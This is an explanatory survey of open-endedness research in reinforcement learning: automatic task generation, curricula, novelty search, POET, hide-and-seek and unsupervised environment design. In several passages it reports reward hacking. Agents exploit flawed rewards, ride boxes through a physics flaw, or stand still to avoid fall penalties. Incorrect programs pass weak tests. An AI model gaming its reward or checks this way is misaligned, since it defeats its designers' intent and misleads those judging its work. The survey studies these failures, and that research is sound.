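# Open-endedness research in reinforcement learning: can tasks be generated without human designers?

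## What does a human task designer do, and why try to replace one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a neural network, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, the environment returns a number called a reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers have used the method to play Go and Atari games, control walking robots and improve language models. In most of this work, people build the environment, write the rule that produces the reward and pick the problems the agent practises on. The task designer is whoever makes these decisions, whether one engineer or a whole laboratory. Open-endedness researchers try to give this work to an algorithm that keeps producing tasks that are new and that an agent can still learn from.

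### A robot learns to cross hurdles

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained simulated bodies to run obstacle courses. Their simplest body is a two-legged walker with six motorised joints, which cannot move sideways. The simulation's *state* at each instant is the position and speed of every body part and the shape of the ground. The agent receives part of that state as an *observation*. The walker's observation includes its joint angles and speeds and the height of the ground at 50 points, from two metres behind it to eight metres ahead. The agent's *policy*, a neural network, turns the observation into an *action*, which for the walker is a turning force for each joint. A physics engine works out what happens next, and the *reward function* converts the result into a number. The walker is rewarded mostly for forward speed, with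 deductions for effort and for letting the torso drop or tilt too far. An *episode* is one attempt at one course, and it ends early if the walker falls.

Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to increase the expected total reward over an episode:

J(θ) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually just below one, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rule runs the current policy many times and compares the reward that followed each action with the agent's learned estimate of the reward in that situation. It then makes actions that did better than estimated more likely. Heess and colleagues used a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

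By the end of training, the walker could jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and crouch under platforms, although its reward had no term for jumping or crouching. A humanoid body with 21 motorised joints was harder to train. Its results varied considerably between runs with the same settings, and the researchers described some of its gaits as "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". So varied obstacles can replace some, but not all, of the detail that a designer would otherwise write into the reward.

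### The designer's four jobs

The code for a single task can be quite short. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) write each task as a simulated world with four functions. One of their examples is crossing a bridge with moving segments. A "reset" function puts the agent at the start of the bridge, a "step" function moves the agent and the segments, a "reward" function gives the agent credit for progress across, and a "terminated" function ends the attempt if the agent falls off. Writing this code is one of four jobs. Someone also has to choose which tasks the agent will meet, put them in order, and decide how to judge the agent after training.

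| Job | What the designer decides | What Heess and colleagues chose |
|---|---|---|
| Building the world | The physics, the objects, what the agent observes and how it can act | A physics engine, three bodies, five kinds of terrain |
| Defining the goal and its reward | What counts as success, and the formula that scores it | Forward speed, with small penalties |
| Choosing the range and order of tasks | Which tasks can occur, and when | Limits on obstacle sizes; some courses with steadily taller hurdles |
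| Setting the final test | How to judge the trained agent | Separate easy and hard courses; changes in friction and slope |

In this experiment, a program laid out a new course for every episode. This is procedural generation, which means producing levels by program instead of by hand. A level is one concrete setting of an adjustable environment. But people had chosen the kinds of terrain and set limits on how the program could vary them.

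### Labour

The most common complaint about task design is the amount of work it takes. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, tried to measure how much trained robots' performance depends on that work. They took three tasks from a standard robotics suite, replaced one hand-made choice at a time with a generic default, and retrained. A simulated humanoid scored 7,554 with every choice in place. It scored 67 when the network's output went to the motors as raw torque, and 0 when the agent received the simulator's entire raw state instead of selected features. A robot hand's score fell from 38,777 to 0 when the reward was sparse, meaning almost always zero. Some choices made little difference; a four-legged robot did about as well without its hand-written rule for ending failed episodes early.

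The choices also interact, so they are difficult to automate one at a time. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reward for the four-legged robot, and the result matched the human design (0.986 against 0.973 on their measure). When GPT-4 had to write both the reward and the observations, the score dropped to 0.196. A current model might do much better, but the interaction does not depend on the model. In all three environments they mapped, the researchers found designs that no single change would improve but that were still far from the best.

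Software tasks have a similar problem. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project on agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes hand-written tasks as laborious to produce because the instruction, the starting configuration and the reward must all agree. Its generator therefore checks that each task's scoring program returns 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference finished state. A task can pass this check and still be wrong if the scoring program and the reference state are based on the same misreading of the instruction, so a separate stage looks for such errors.

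### Rewards that agents exploit

Forward speed is an unusually simple reward. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses a weighted sum of 14 reward terms for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid. Designers mostly find such weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found through correspondence with the researchers behind eight self-driving papers that all eight teams wrote a formula and then adjusted it by hand until the agent drove acceptably.

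A reward produced this way can still have flaws that the agent finds before the designer does. Reward hacking means scoring highly by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing what the designer intended. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) notes that it is nicknamed the "King Midas problem". In *Learning and Adapting Agile Locomotion Skills by Transferring Experience* (2023), a four-legged robot was supposed to run and jump over low hurdles. In some runs it stepped over them unnaturally. In others it tried to somersault past them, failed, and never found anything better.

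*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides firmer evidence from the walking and crawling rewards of HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both co-authors of the study. But the researchers also scripted two behaviours, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and these earned comparable reward. This shows a flaw in the walking reward without relying on the raters' judgement.

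Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there, but it may misfire in a situation the designer never considered, such as a new type of terrain. This matters for open-endedness because a task generator is meant to produce situations nobody considered. Heess and colleagues found that more variety made a simple reward work better, which seems to conflict with this explanation, but the two findings are probably compatible. Moving forward is a sensible goal on any obstacle course, so one reward could serve for all of them, but it would be useless for kicking a ball at a target. A generator that goes beyond one family of tasks needs new rewards as well as new environments.

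### Tasks that run out

An agent that has mastered its only game has nothing more to learn from it. In *Towards Truly Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning*, Parker-Holder (2022) argues that even when a system generates its own levels, progress will level off once the agent can solve everything in the range that people specified. Parker-Holder does not measure this, but it is hard to see how it could be false. Specifying a larger range would delay the plateau but not prevent it.

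The designer has to decide what the agent should practise next. The simplest policy is domain randomisation, which draws each level at random from a fixed range, so the agent spends much of its practice on levels it has already mastered or cannot yet attempt. A curriculum instead arranges tasks in a useful order, typically from easy to hard. Heess and colleagues found that the walker improved faster on courses where the hurdles grew gradually taller than on courses that mixed low and high hurdles. This is because the agent has to clear an obstacle by luck before it can learn from the success, and that almost never happens with tall hurdles.

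A person can order hurdles by height, but other tasks have no obvious scale of difficulty. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) trains a four-legged robot on 13 kinds of terrain, including mazes and clusters of floating islands, and the procedurally generated ones may have no clear ranking. It uses an automatic curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that an algorithm chooses according to the agent's progress. The algorithm records how often the robot succeeds at each configuration and favours those with middling success rates. With about a million simulations running in parallel, the robot reached 73% average success, against 54% for an earlier adaptive method. On a separate task, threading a nut onto a bolt with a robot arm, the new method reached 70%, against 6% for random sampling. On an easier insertion task, every method reached about 98% given enough simulation, so the order of practice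 seems to matter most when the task is hard.

This large gain came from automating part of one job. People still chose the 13 terrains and wrote a seven-term reward, and the algorithm picked from a fixed list of 104,000 configurations. The paper lists this as a limitation and leaves open which configurations to make available.

### The final test

A test has to resemble the conditions in which people will use the agent and stay separate from training. Park and colleagues give the example of a robot that unloads dishwashers. Nobody can model every way a dishwasher might be loaded, so the designer builds a sample, uses part of it to guide the design of the training environment and holds back the rest for testing. Each new use needs its own sample. If a generator produces skills that nobody planned for, there may be no suitable test ready.

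Even so, the argument for automating the test is weaker than for automating the other jobs. People use the test to define the agent's purpose, and a system that set its own test could report success whatever the agent had learned.

### Language models and answers that a program can check

Developers of language models face the same four jobs. The task is a question, and the action is the text of an answer. Some questions allow a verifiable reward, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) defines as one that a program can check, rather than one that a second, learned model judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic and games among the suitable domains. Reward hacking is still possible there, for example when an incorrect program passes weak test cases. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic training step, in which the model writes several answers to one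 question, a verifier scores each 1 or 0, and an update makes answers like the passing ones more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a prominent way to compute that update, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. GRPO scores each attempt at a question against the other attempts. In the standard version, the score is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RLVP* (2026) proposes to restore differences between the scores by penalising bad steps that a program can detect. The other remedy is to supply questions that the model sometimes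 gets right, which is the same problem as the robot's hurdle.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) makes the most ambitious argument for replacing the designer. Clune describes the usual route to general AI as a manual one, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and someone eventually has to fit them all together. He proposes instead an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of this as possible for itself. The approach has three pillars. The first is learned architectures, where a search procedure finds the structure of the neural network. The second is learned learning algorithms, where training on many tasks produces a network that is better at learning new ones. The third is generated environments, where an algorithm produces the training tasks, including their reward functions. Open-endedness research in reinforcement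 learning belongs mainly to this third pillar, which Clune considered the least studied and probably the hardest.

Two observations support the proposal. First, computer vision researchers began by programming systems by hand, then designed visual features by hand for a learning algorithm to combine, and from about 2012 had algorithms learn the whole system. Results improved at each step, and Clune expected learning to replace the hand-designed parts of machine learning too. Second, Darwinian evolution, a simple process with no designer, has already produced general intelligence once. Clune conceded that evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows how much of it an artificial version could avoid. He thought this route was more likely than the manual one to produce general intelligence first, but was highly uncertain.

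For environments, the argument is that people do not know which ones would lead to general intelligence or in what order an agent should encounter them, which may depend on what the agent can already do. Making them all by hand would be slow and expensive, and human imagination would limit the result. Letting agents compete inside one fixed world is not enough either, because an agent that only plays virtual football will not learn to drive or write poetry. Clune's first attempt, a program that evolved obstacle courses, had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because its settings could describe gaps and tree stumps but not a door or a game of chess.

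The analogy with computer vision is weakest when it comes to choosing a goal for the generator. Vision researchers could use labelled images to test whether a learned feature was better than a hand-made one, but there is no comparable score for a set of training environments. Clune considers rewarding the generator for making agents more intelligent but rejects the idea, partly because no one agrees on how to measure intelligence and partly because such a measure would give no guidance early on, much as an IQ test would be useless for selecting among bacteria. Clune prefers algorithms that endlessly generate new challenges along with agents that can solve them, but in 2019 left open exactly what such an algorithm should reward.

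## How can a program keep inventing new tasks?

One possible answer to the question Clune left open is to reward only novelty. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary algorithms, first developed this idea for agents and later worked with Clune to extend it to tasks.

### Stepping stones

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful it tends to be as a guide. Search algorithms usually reward a candidate for getting closer to the goal, but reaching it often requires *stepping stones*, intermediate results that do not resemble the goal and may even look like steps away from it. They give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer tries to pull free. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers together. They call a problem *deceptive* when rewarding apparent progress leads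 the search into such dead ends. A designer who knew the stepping stones could reward each one in turn, but for an ambitious goal they are hard or impossible to identify beforehand.

Their alternative is *novelty search*. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes slightly altered copies of the best. Novelty search leaves this procedure alone and changes only the score, which becomes the candidate's average distance from the most similar behaviours seen so far:

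ρ(x) = (1/k) [ dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ) ]

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. Including the archive makes the search less likely to go back to old behaviours. For a two-legged robot, falling over in a new way gets a high score at first. Once the search has used up the easy ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

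Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. The goal-directed version rewarded the robot for finishing near the goal. Novelty search rewarded it for finishing where few robots had finished before. A third version picked parents at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded, after 18,274 attempts on average | 40 of 40, after 56,334 attempts | 21 of 40 |
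| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than choosing at random. In the last row, part of the outer wall was gone, so the robot could keep finishing in new places by wandering in slightly different directions, and it learned almost nothing about mazes. Rewarding novelty had therefore worked partly because the walls limited where the robot could go. Novelty is a useful guide when the world is built so that doing something new requires learning something.

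People also chose what counted as a different behaviour. When the researchers described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places could have the same description. However, recording the robot's position 200 times per attempt worked about as well as recording only where it finished.

### Terrains and walkers that evolve together

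The maze itself never changed, so there was nothing left to do once a robot had solved it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the tasks evolve too. POET is the obstacle-course program that Clune discussed. It keeps a population of pairs, each made up of a terrain and a neural network that controls a two-legged walker on that terrain. A run starts with one pair, flat ground and an untrained network, and then repeats these steps:

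1. **Mutate the terrains.** Once a walker scores at least 200 on its terrain, that terrain can have "children". A terrain is a short list of numbers giving the range of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. A mutation nudges some of these numbers, for example by raising the maximum stump height by 0.2.
2. **Filter the children.** The program discards a new terrain unless a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. This *minimal criterion* removes terrains that are too hard or too easy. Among the rest, the program favours those least like the terrains it already has. When the population is full, the oldest pair makes way.
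3. **Train each walker on its own terrain.**
4. **Try transfers.** The program regularly tests walkers on one another's terrains, both as they are and after one step of training. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The scores come from a reward that people wrote. A walker earns 130 times the distance it moves forward, minus small penalties for tilting and effort, and loses 100 if it falls. A terrain counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. The minimal criterion is a crude way to find terrains worth practising on, because it uses only the current score. Later methods try to estimate *regret*, the gap between that score and the best achievable one.

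For the training step, POET uses evolution strategies (ES), a method that needs only the total score of each attempt. It makes n randomly altered copies of the network's weights θ, runs them all, and moves the weights towards the alterations that did well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · (E₁ε₁ + … + Eₙεₙ)

Each εᵢ is a random alteration, Eᵢ is the score of the copy that received it, σ sets the size of the alterations, and α sets the size of the update. Wang and colleagues used 512 copies per step. Any reinforcement learning algorithm could replace ES.

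POET makes use of stepping stones by transferring agents between terrains. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along with bent knees, which worked well enough there. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a child terrain with small stumps. The copy kept tripping, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump, which nothing on flat ground would have taught it. At iteration 1,175, POET copied the upright walker back to the flat terrain, where further training brought its score to 349. The original shuffler reached 309 with the same amount of training.

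In each of three runs, POET tried about 19,000 times to replace a terrain's agent with one from another terrain, and about half of these transfers succeeded. That figure overstates the value of transfers, because scores are noisy and the incoming agent could win by luck. Better evidence of their value is that POET solved none of the terrains in its hardest category when the researchers turned transfer off.

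### Direct training and a hand-built curriculum

Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could solve the terrains that POET had solved. They took individual terrains from POET runs and used ES to train new walkers from scratch, five times on each terrain. The best scores were 17.9 on the terrain with wide gaps, 39.6 on the one with rough ground and 13.6 on the one with high stumps, all far short of 230. The walkers had learned to move forward and then stop at the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

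For a fairer comparison, the researchers used a curriculum that started a walker on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings in small random steps towards a target terrain, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. This often worked for the easiest of three categories of target but not for the other two. The hardest category combined stumps, gaps and roughness at 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in the standard "hardcore" version of the walking task.

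There are two reasons to read this comparison with care. The targets were all terrains that POET had already solved, so POET could not lose. It was never given a terrain chosen in advance, and the researchers say that it cannot guarantee reaching one. The amount of training given to the curriculum is also debatable. It matched what POET had used on the target terrain and its direct ancestors, but POET was training up to 20 walkers at once, and some of the others may have contributed only failed transfers to that line. Counting all of POET's training would be unfair to POET, since the same run solved many other terrains.

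The hand-built curriculum was also simple, and a skilled engineer might have done better by adjusting it after each failure. The experiment shows that one plausible curriculum, which moved directly from easy tasks to hard ones, missed skills that a branching search found. It doesn't show that human-designed curricula do worse in general.

### Drawing terrain with neural networks

POET's list of settings had maximum values, such as 5 for stump height and 10 for gap width, so the program would eventually run out of new terrain. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Early networks are so simple that they produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations change the connection weights and add nodes and connections, and the landscapes gradually become more intricate.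 In theory, such a network can produce any landscape at any level of detail.

The original program judged novelty by comparing settings such as stump height, but a landscape drawn by a network has no such settings. The replacement measure considers only how walkers perform on a terrain. The program runs every current and archived walker on it, clips very low and very high scores, and ranks the walkers. Two terrains are far apart if the walkers rank very differently on them. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and may come last on flat ground, but it may come first among stumps. Because the measure uses only rankings, it would work equally well for mazes or driving. The program needed about 82% more computation with this measure than with the hand-made one to produce equally varied and difficult terrains of the original kind. A stricter rule for transfers saved about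 20% of the computation and cut the share of resident walkers replaced by visitors from 50% to 22%, which suggests that many of the earlier replacements were indeed flukes.

Wang and colleagues also needed a way to tell whether the program was still inventing anything. Their measure is ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A terrain adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

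- It was neither too easy nor too hard when the program tested it against every walker produced so far in the run.
- A walker eventually solved it.

The first condition excludes terrains that old walkers can already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones. Over five runs of each version, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost linearly and was still rising when the experiment ended at 60,000. The rise slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations, which the researchers attributed to harder terrains taking longer to solve.

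The curve is good evidence that the original program stopped because it ran out of terrain. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a longer run, and the researchers expected the count to flatten eventually, when no new passable obstacle courses remained. ANNECS also counts every qualifying terrain equally. A steady rise shows that the program keeps finding terrains that its existing walkers cannot easily cross, but not that the new skills are useful for anything else. The walkers tended to specialize in one kind of terrain.

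The researchers again compared POET with ordinary training, this time on 15 terrains from early, middle and late in the runs. They added PPO, the algorithm Heess and colleagues used to train their hurdling walker, and a different curriculum, which began with flat ground and stretched it vertically, 2% at a time, into the target landscape. Much as before, these methods could solve early terrains but did far worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

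### Opponents as a source of tasks

A program can also get new tasks without changing the terrain, by training agents against each other. Whenever one side improves, the other faces a harder problem. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this with a simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019).

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game. After that, each hider receives +1 at every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

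The agents passed through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
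6. Hiders locked every box before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box riding was new and effective, but it was possible only because a flaw in the simulated physics let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding.

Competition has an advantage over rewarding novelty directly, because a person doesn't have to specify which differences are interesting. Baker and colleagues also trained agents with a bonus for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved boxes a great deal when the bonus considered only the boxes' positions, but much less when it covered everything the agents could observe, presumably because there were so many trivial ways to do something new. As in the maze with missing walls, a person had to choose which differences to reward. In hide-and-seek, competing against an opponent made that choice unnecessary,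 because a new arrangement of boxes helped a team only if it affected who could see whom.

But competition does not always keep producing new problems. Lehman and Stanley list three ways earlier experiments had stalled: the two sides settled into a balance of mediocre strategies, cycled through the same strategies, or became so unequal that the weaker side had nothing to learn from. Hide-and-seek progressed through fewer stages when the researchers varied the arena less, and agents trained with small batches of data never reached the fourth stage. Baker and colleagues thought the game would probably not go beyond six stages without changes to the environment. The skills were also hard to reuse. On three of five separate tests of memory, counting and building, agents with hide-and-seek experience learned faster and scored higher than both comparison groups, but the gains were modest.

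### Defining open-endedness

An ANNECS curve works for terrains and a list of stages works for hide-and-seek, but the two cannot be compared. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a definition that covers both. A system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, which could be terrains, trained agents or scientific papers. An *observer* watches them and tries to predict later ones. The notation ℓ(t, T) means the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E means the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

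*Novelty* means that, for an observer who stops learning at any time t, there is always a less predictable artifact further ahead:

for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

*Learnability* means that seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict:

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who follows a research laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading each set of papers helps the student predict the next. A later paper, *ROTATE* (2025), adopts the definition and presents a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates.

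White noise fails the test, which requires both novelty and learnability. An observer watching random dots on a television gradually learns how often each shade appears. After that, every picture is equally unpredictable, so none is more surprising than the last, and the noise doesn't meet the novelty requirement. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the observer may go on being surprised, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence doesn't meet the learnability requirement. A definition based on surprise alone would have trouble excluding this second case.

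A system that plays a fixed game can pass the test, at least for a while. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, improved by playing against itself, and its artifacts are the successive versions of its policy. Its moves surprised expert players, who could improve by studying them. But an observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new, and an average player would eventually be unable to follow. A system can also pass the test without having explored its game thoroughly. Researchers later found strategies that beat programs of the same type and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

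POET also meets the definition for a time. Its mutations produce terrains that an observer would not have predicted, and because each mutation is small, a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to what it looks like. Hughes and colleagues expect novelty to end once the walkers can solve every terrain that POET's settings allow. They call such a system *finitely* open-ended, meaning that it meets the definition up to some time horizon. They estimate that AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, meets it for about a month of training.

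The definition is precise once someone has chosen an observer and a measure of error, but those choices strongly affect what counts as open-ended. The error measure determines which features of an artifact matter, as the choice of behaviour did in novelty search. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers and suggest asking people for their judgements, in the spirit of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. A single unhelpful artifact could violate the learnability condition, so they also suggest a looser version in which more history only rarely makes predictions worse.

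Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make the more basic objection that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose measuring how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given average reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward in a way that requires it to accumulate useful information at a steady rate.

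They work this out for *bandits*, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees a reward. A bandit with a finite list of actions is never open-ended, because there is a limited amount to learn about which action to pick. Their open-ended example amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. Most of the values are negative, but about one in six is positive. The agent turns on any finite set of switches and sees a noisy total of their values, so it can always earn more by identifying more good switches. This answers the objection about usefulness, but the definition also counts finding the millionth good switch as progress, although few people would call that a new kind of task.

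### What people fixed in advance

The switches example shows that a task space can be infinite and still monotonous. This helps in comparing the systems in this section, which differ in how much they can vary but all work inside a world that people specified.

| System | What the program could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | The robot's controller | The maze, the sensors, what counts as a different behaviour |
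| POET | The sizes of a few kinds of obstacle; the walkers' controllers | The obstacle types and their maximum sizes, the walker's body, the reward, the score thresholds |
| Enhanced POET | The shape of the ground; the walkers' controllers | The two-dimensional world, the walker's body, the reward, the score thresholds |
| Hide-and-seek | Both teams' strategies; the layout of the arena, at random | The objects and physics, the available actions, the rules, the team reward |

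Enhanced POET widened the space of tasks the most. Its networks can generate landscapes that no one imagined, but each is still a strip of ground for the same walker to cross from left to right. Wang and colleagues argue that the domain imposes this limit and that the algorithm could keep inventing tasks indefinitely in a richer one. Their novelty measure supports the claim because it requires no knowledge of the domain, but they tested it only on obstacle courses.

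The reward is harder to generate without a human designer than the terrain is. POET used the same reward function on every terrain. Wang and colleagues suggested evolving a separate reward for each environment, along with the walker's body, but left both for future work.

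## How does a generator choose tasks worth learning from?

POET's score limits for new terrains worked because people knew how the walker's reward behaved, but the same limits would be useless in a maze or a driving game. A generator that works in many environments needs a more general way to recognise a useful level.

### Unsupervised environment design

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave this problem a name, unsupervised environment design (UED), and a formal statement. A developer supplies an environment with some of its settings left open, such as the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent in a maze. The set of all possible settings is Θ, and each member θ is one level. For a policy π, U(π, θ) is the total reward the agent can expect on that level, with later rewards counting for less.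 A *teacher*, written Λ, takes the current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels:

Λ(π) = a probability distribution over Θ

The agent trains on levels drawn from this distribution, its policy changes, and the teacher produces a new distribution. The aim is a policy that performs well across all of Θ, including on levels not used in training.

Domain randomisation is the simplest teacher, since it ignores the policy. A *minimax* teacher picks the level on which the agent scores lowest. Dennis and colleagues proposed a teacher that picks the level with the greatest regret:

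Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here π* is the best possible policy for level θ. The difference between the last two teachers is easiest to see with three imaginary mazes:

| Maze | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Frontier | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Impossible (goal walled in) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax teacher picks the impossible maze, where the agent can learn nothing. The regret-seeking teacher picks the frontier maze.

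Suppose a fourth maze were solvable but far beyond the agent, with a best score of 1.0 and an agent score of 0. Its regret would be 1.0, so the teacher would choose it over the frontier maze. Dennis and colleagues point out that rewarding faster solutions corrects this. If each step lowers the score by 0.01, a maze with a 10-step solution has a best score of 0.9 and one with a 60-step solution has a best score of 0.4. An agent that scores 0 on both has a regret of 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second, so the teacher starts with the first. Whether regret leads from easy levels to hard ones therefore depends partly on how people write the reward.

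### A second agent as the yardstick

Nobody usually knows the best possible score on a freshly generated level. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, in a method they call Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). The *protagonist* is the agent they want to train, and the *antagonist* is there for comparison. One round goes as follows:

1. The teacher, itself a neural network, builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the walls one at a time.
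2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail, and little for a maze that both can solve. It gets the most reward for mazes that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist cannot, so it has to find new ones as the protagonist improves.

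In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three networks reach one, and the teacher and antagonist together form the best possible response to the protagonist, then the protagonist has a *minimax-regret* policy. Its greatest regret on any level in Θ is as small as any policy could make it. If outcomes divide cleanly into success and failure, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level, then a minimax-regret policy will too.

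However, training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and networks that learn against each other often don't reach one. The teacher and antagonist may also fail to coordinate. In that case, the only proven guarantee is that, at equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

The protagonists still transferred better than the alternatives to difficult, hand-drawn test mazes. In one called Labyrinth, they reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained by a minimax teacher and 0% for agents trained with domain randomisation. In another, called Maze, they succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other agents never did. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents.

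PAIRED did badly when *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) used it to generate car-racing tracks. The teacher found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and these became simpler as training went on. The protagonist ended up driving poorly even on simple tracks, and worse than an agent trained on random ones. Because the antagonist is only a stand-in for the best possible driver, the performance gap between the two agents can grow without the protagonist learning anything useful.

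### Replaying and editing levels

An approach that takes less computation is to generate levels at random and choose which ones to reuse. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced one such method, PLR. After each episode, PLR scores the level by the average size of the error in the agent's running estimate of how much reward it will collect. The error is small on hopeless levels, where the agent expects no reward and gets none, and on mastered levels, where it expects success and succeeds. It should be largest on levels the agent is just starting to solve.

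PLR then draws the next level to replay from a mixture of two distributions:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) · P(score) + ρ · P(staleness)

The first favours levels with high scores, and the second favours levels the agent has not played for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. The parameter ρ sets the balance between the two. On Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated video games, agents trained with PLR scored on average 28% higher on unseen levels than agents that practised on the same 200 levels in random order. The improvement was statistically significant in ten games. PLR remains in use, for example in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025).

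PLR originally lacked a guarantee like PAIRED's. Jiang and colleagues gave it one by changing the score to an estimate of regret and, more surprisingly, by training the agent only on replayed levels. New random levels are now used only for scoring. Their proof shows that if a share q of the training comes from random levels, the agent's worst regret may exceed the minimum by up to 2q times the range of possible scores, even at equilibrium. With scores between 0 and 1 and half the training on random levels, that allowance is 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Training only on replayed levels makes q zero, which removes the allowance.

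The revised method, robust PLR, also worked better in practice. On 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, it beat the original PLR even though its agent learned from half as much driving. In mazes, both versions needed well under 250 million steps to surpass the result PAIRED reached after 3 billion. In these fairly small design spaces, filtering random levels well worked better than training a network to build levels.

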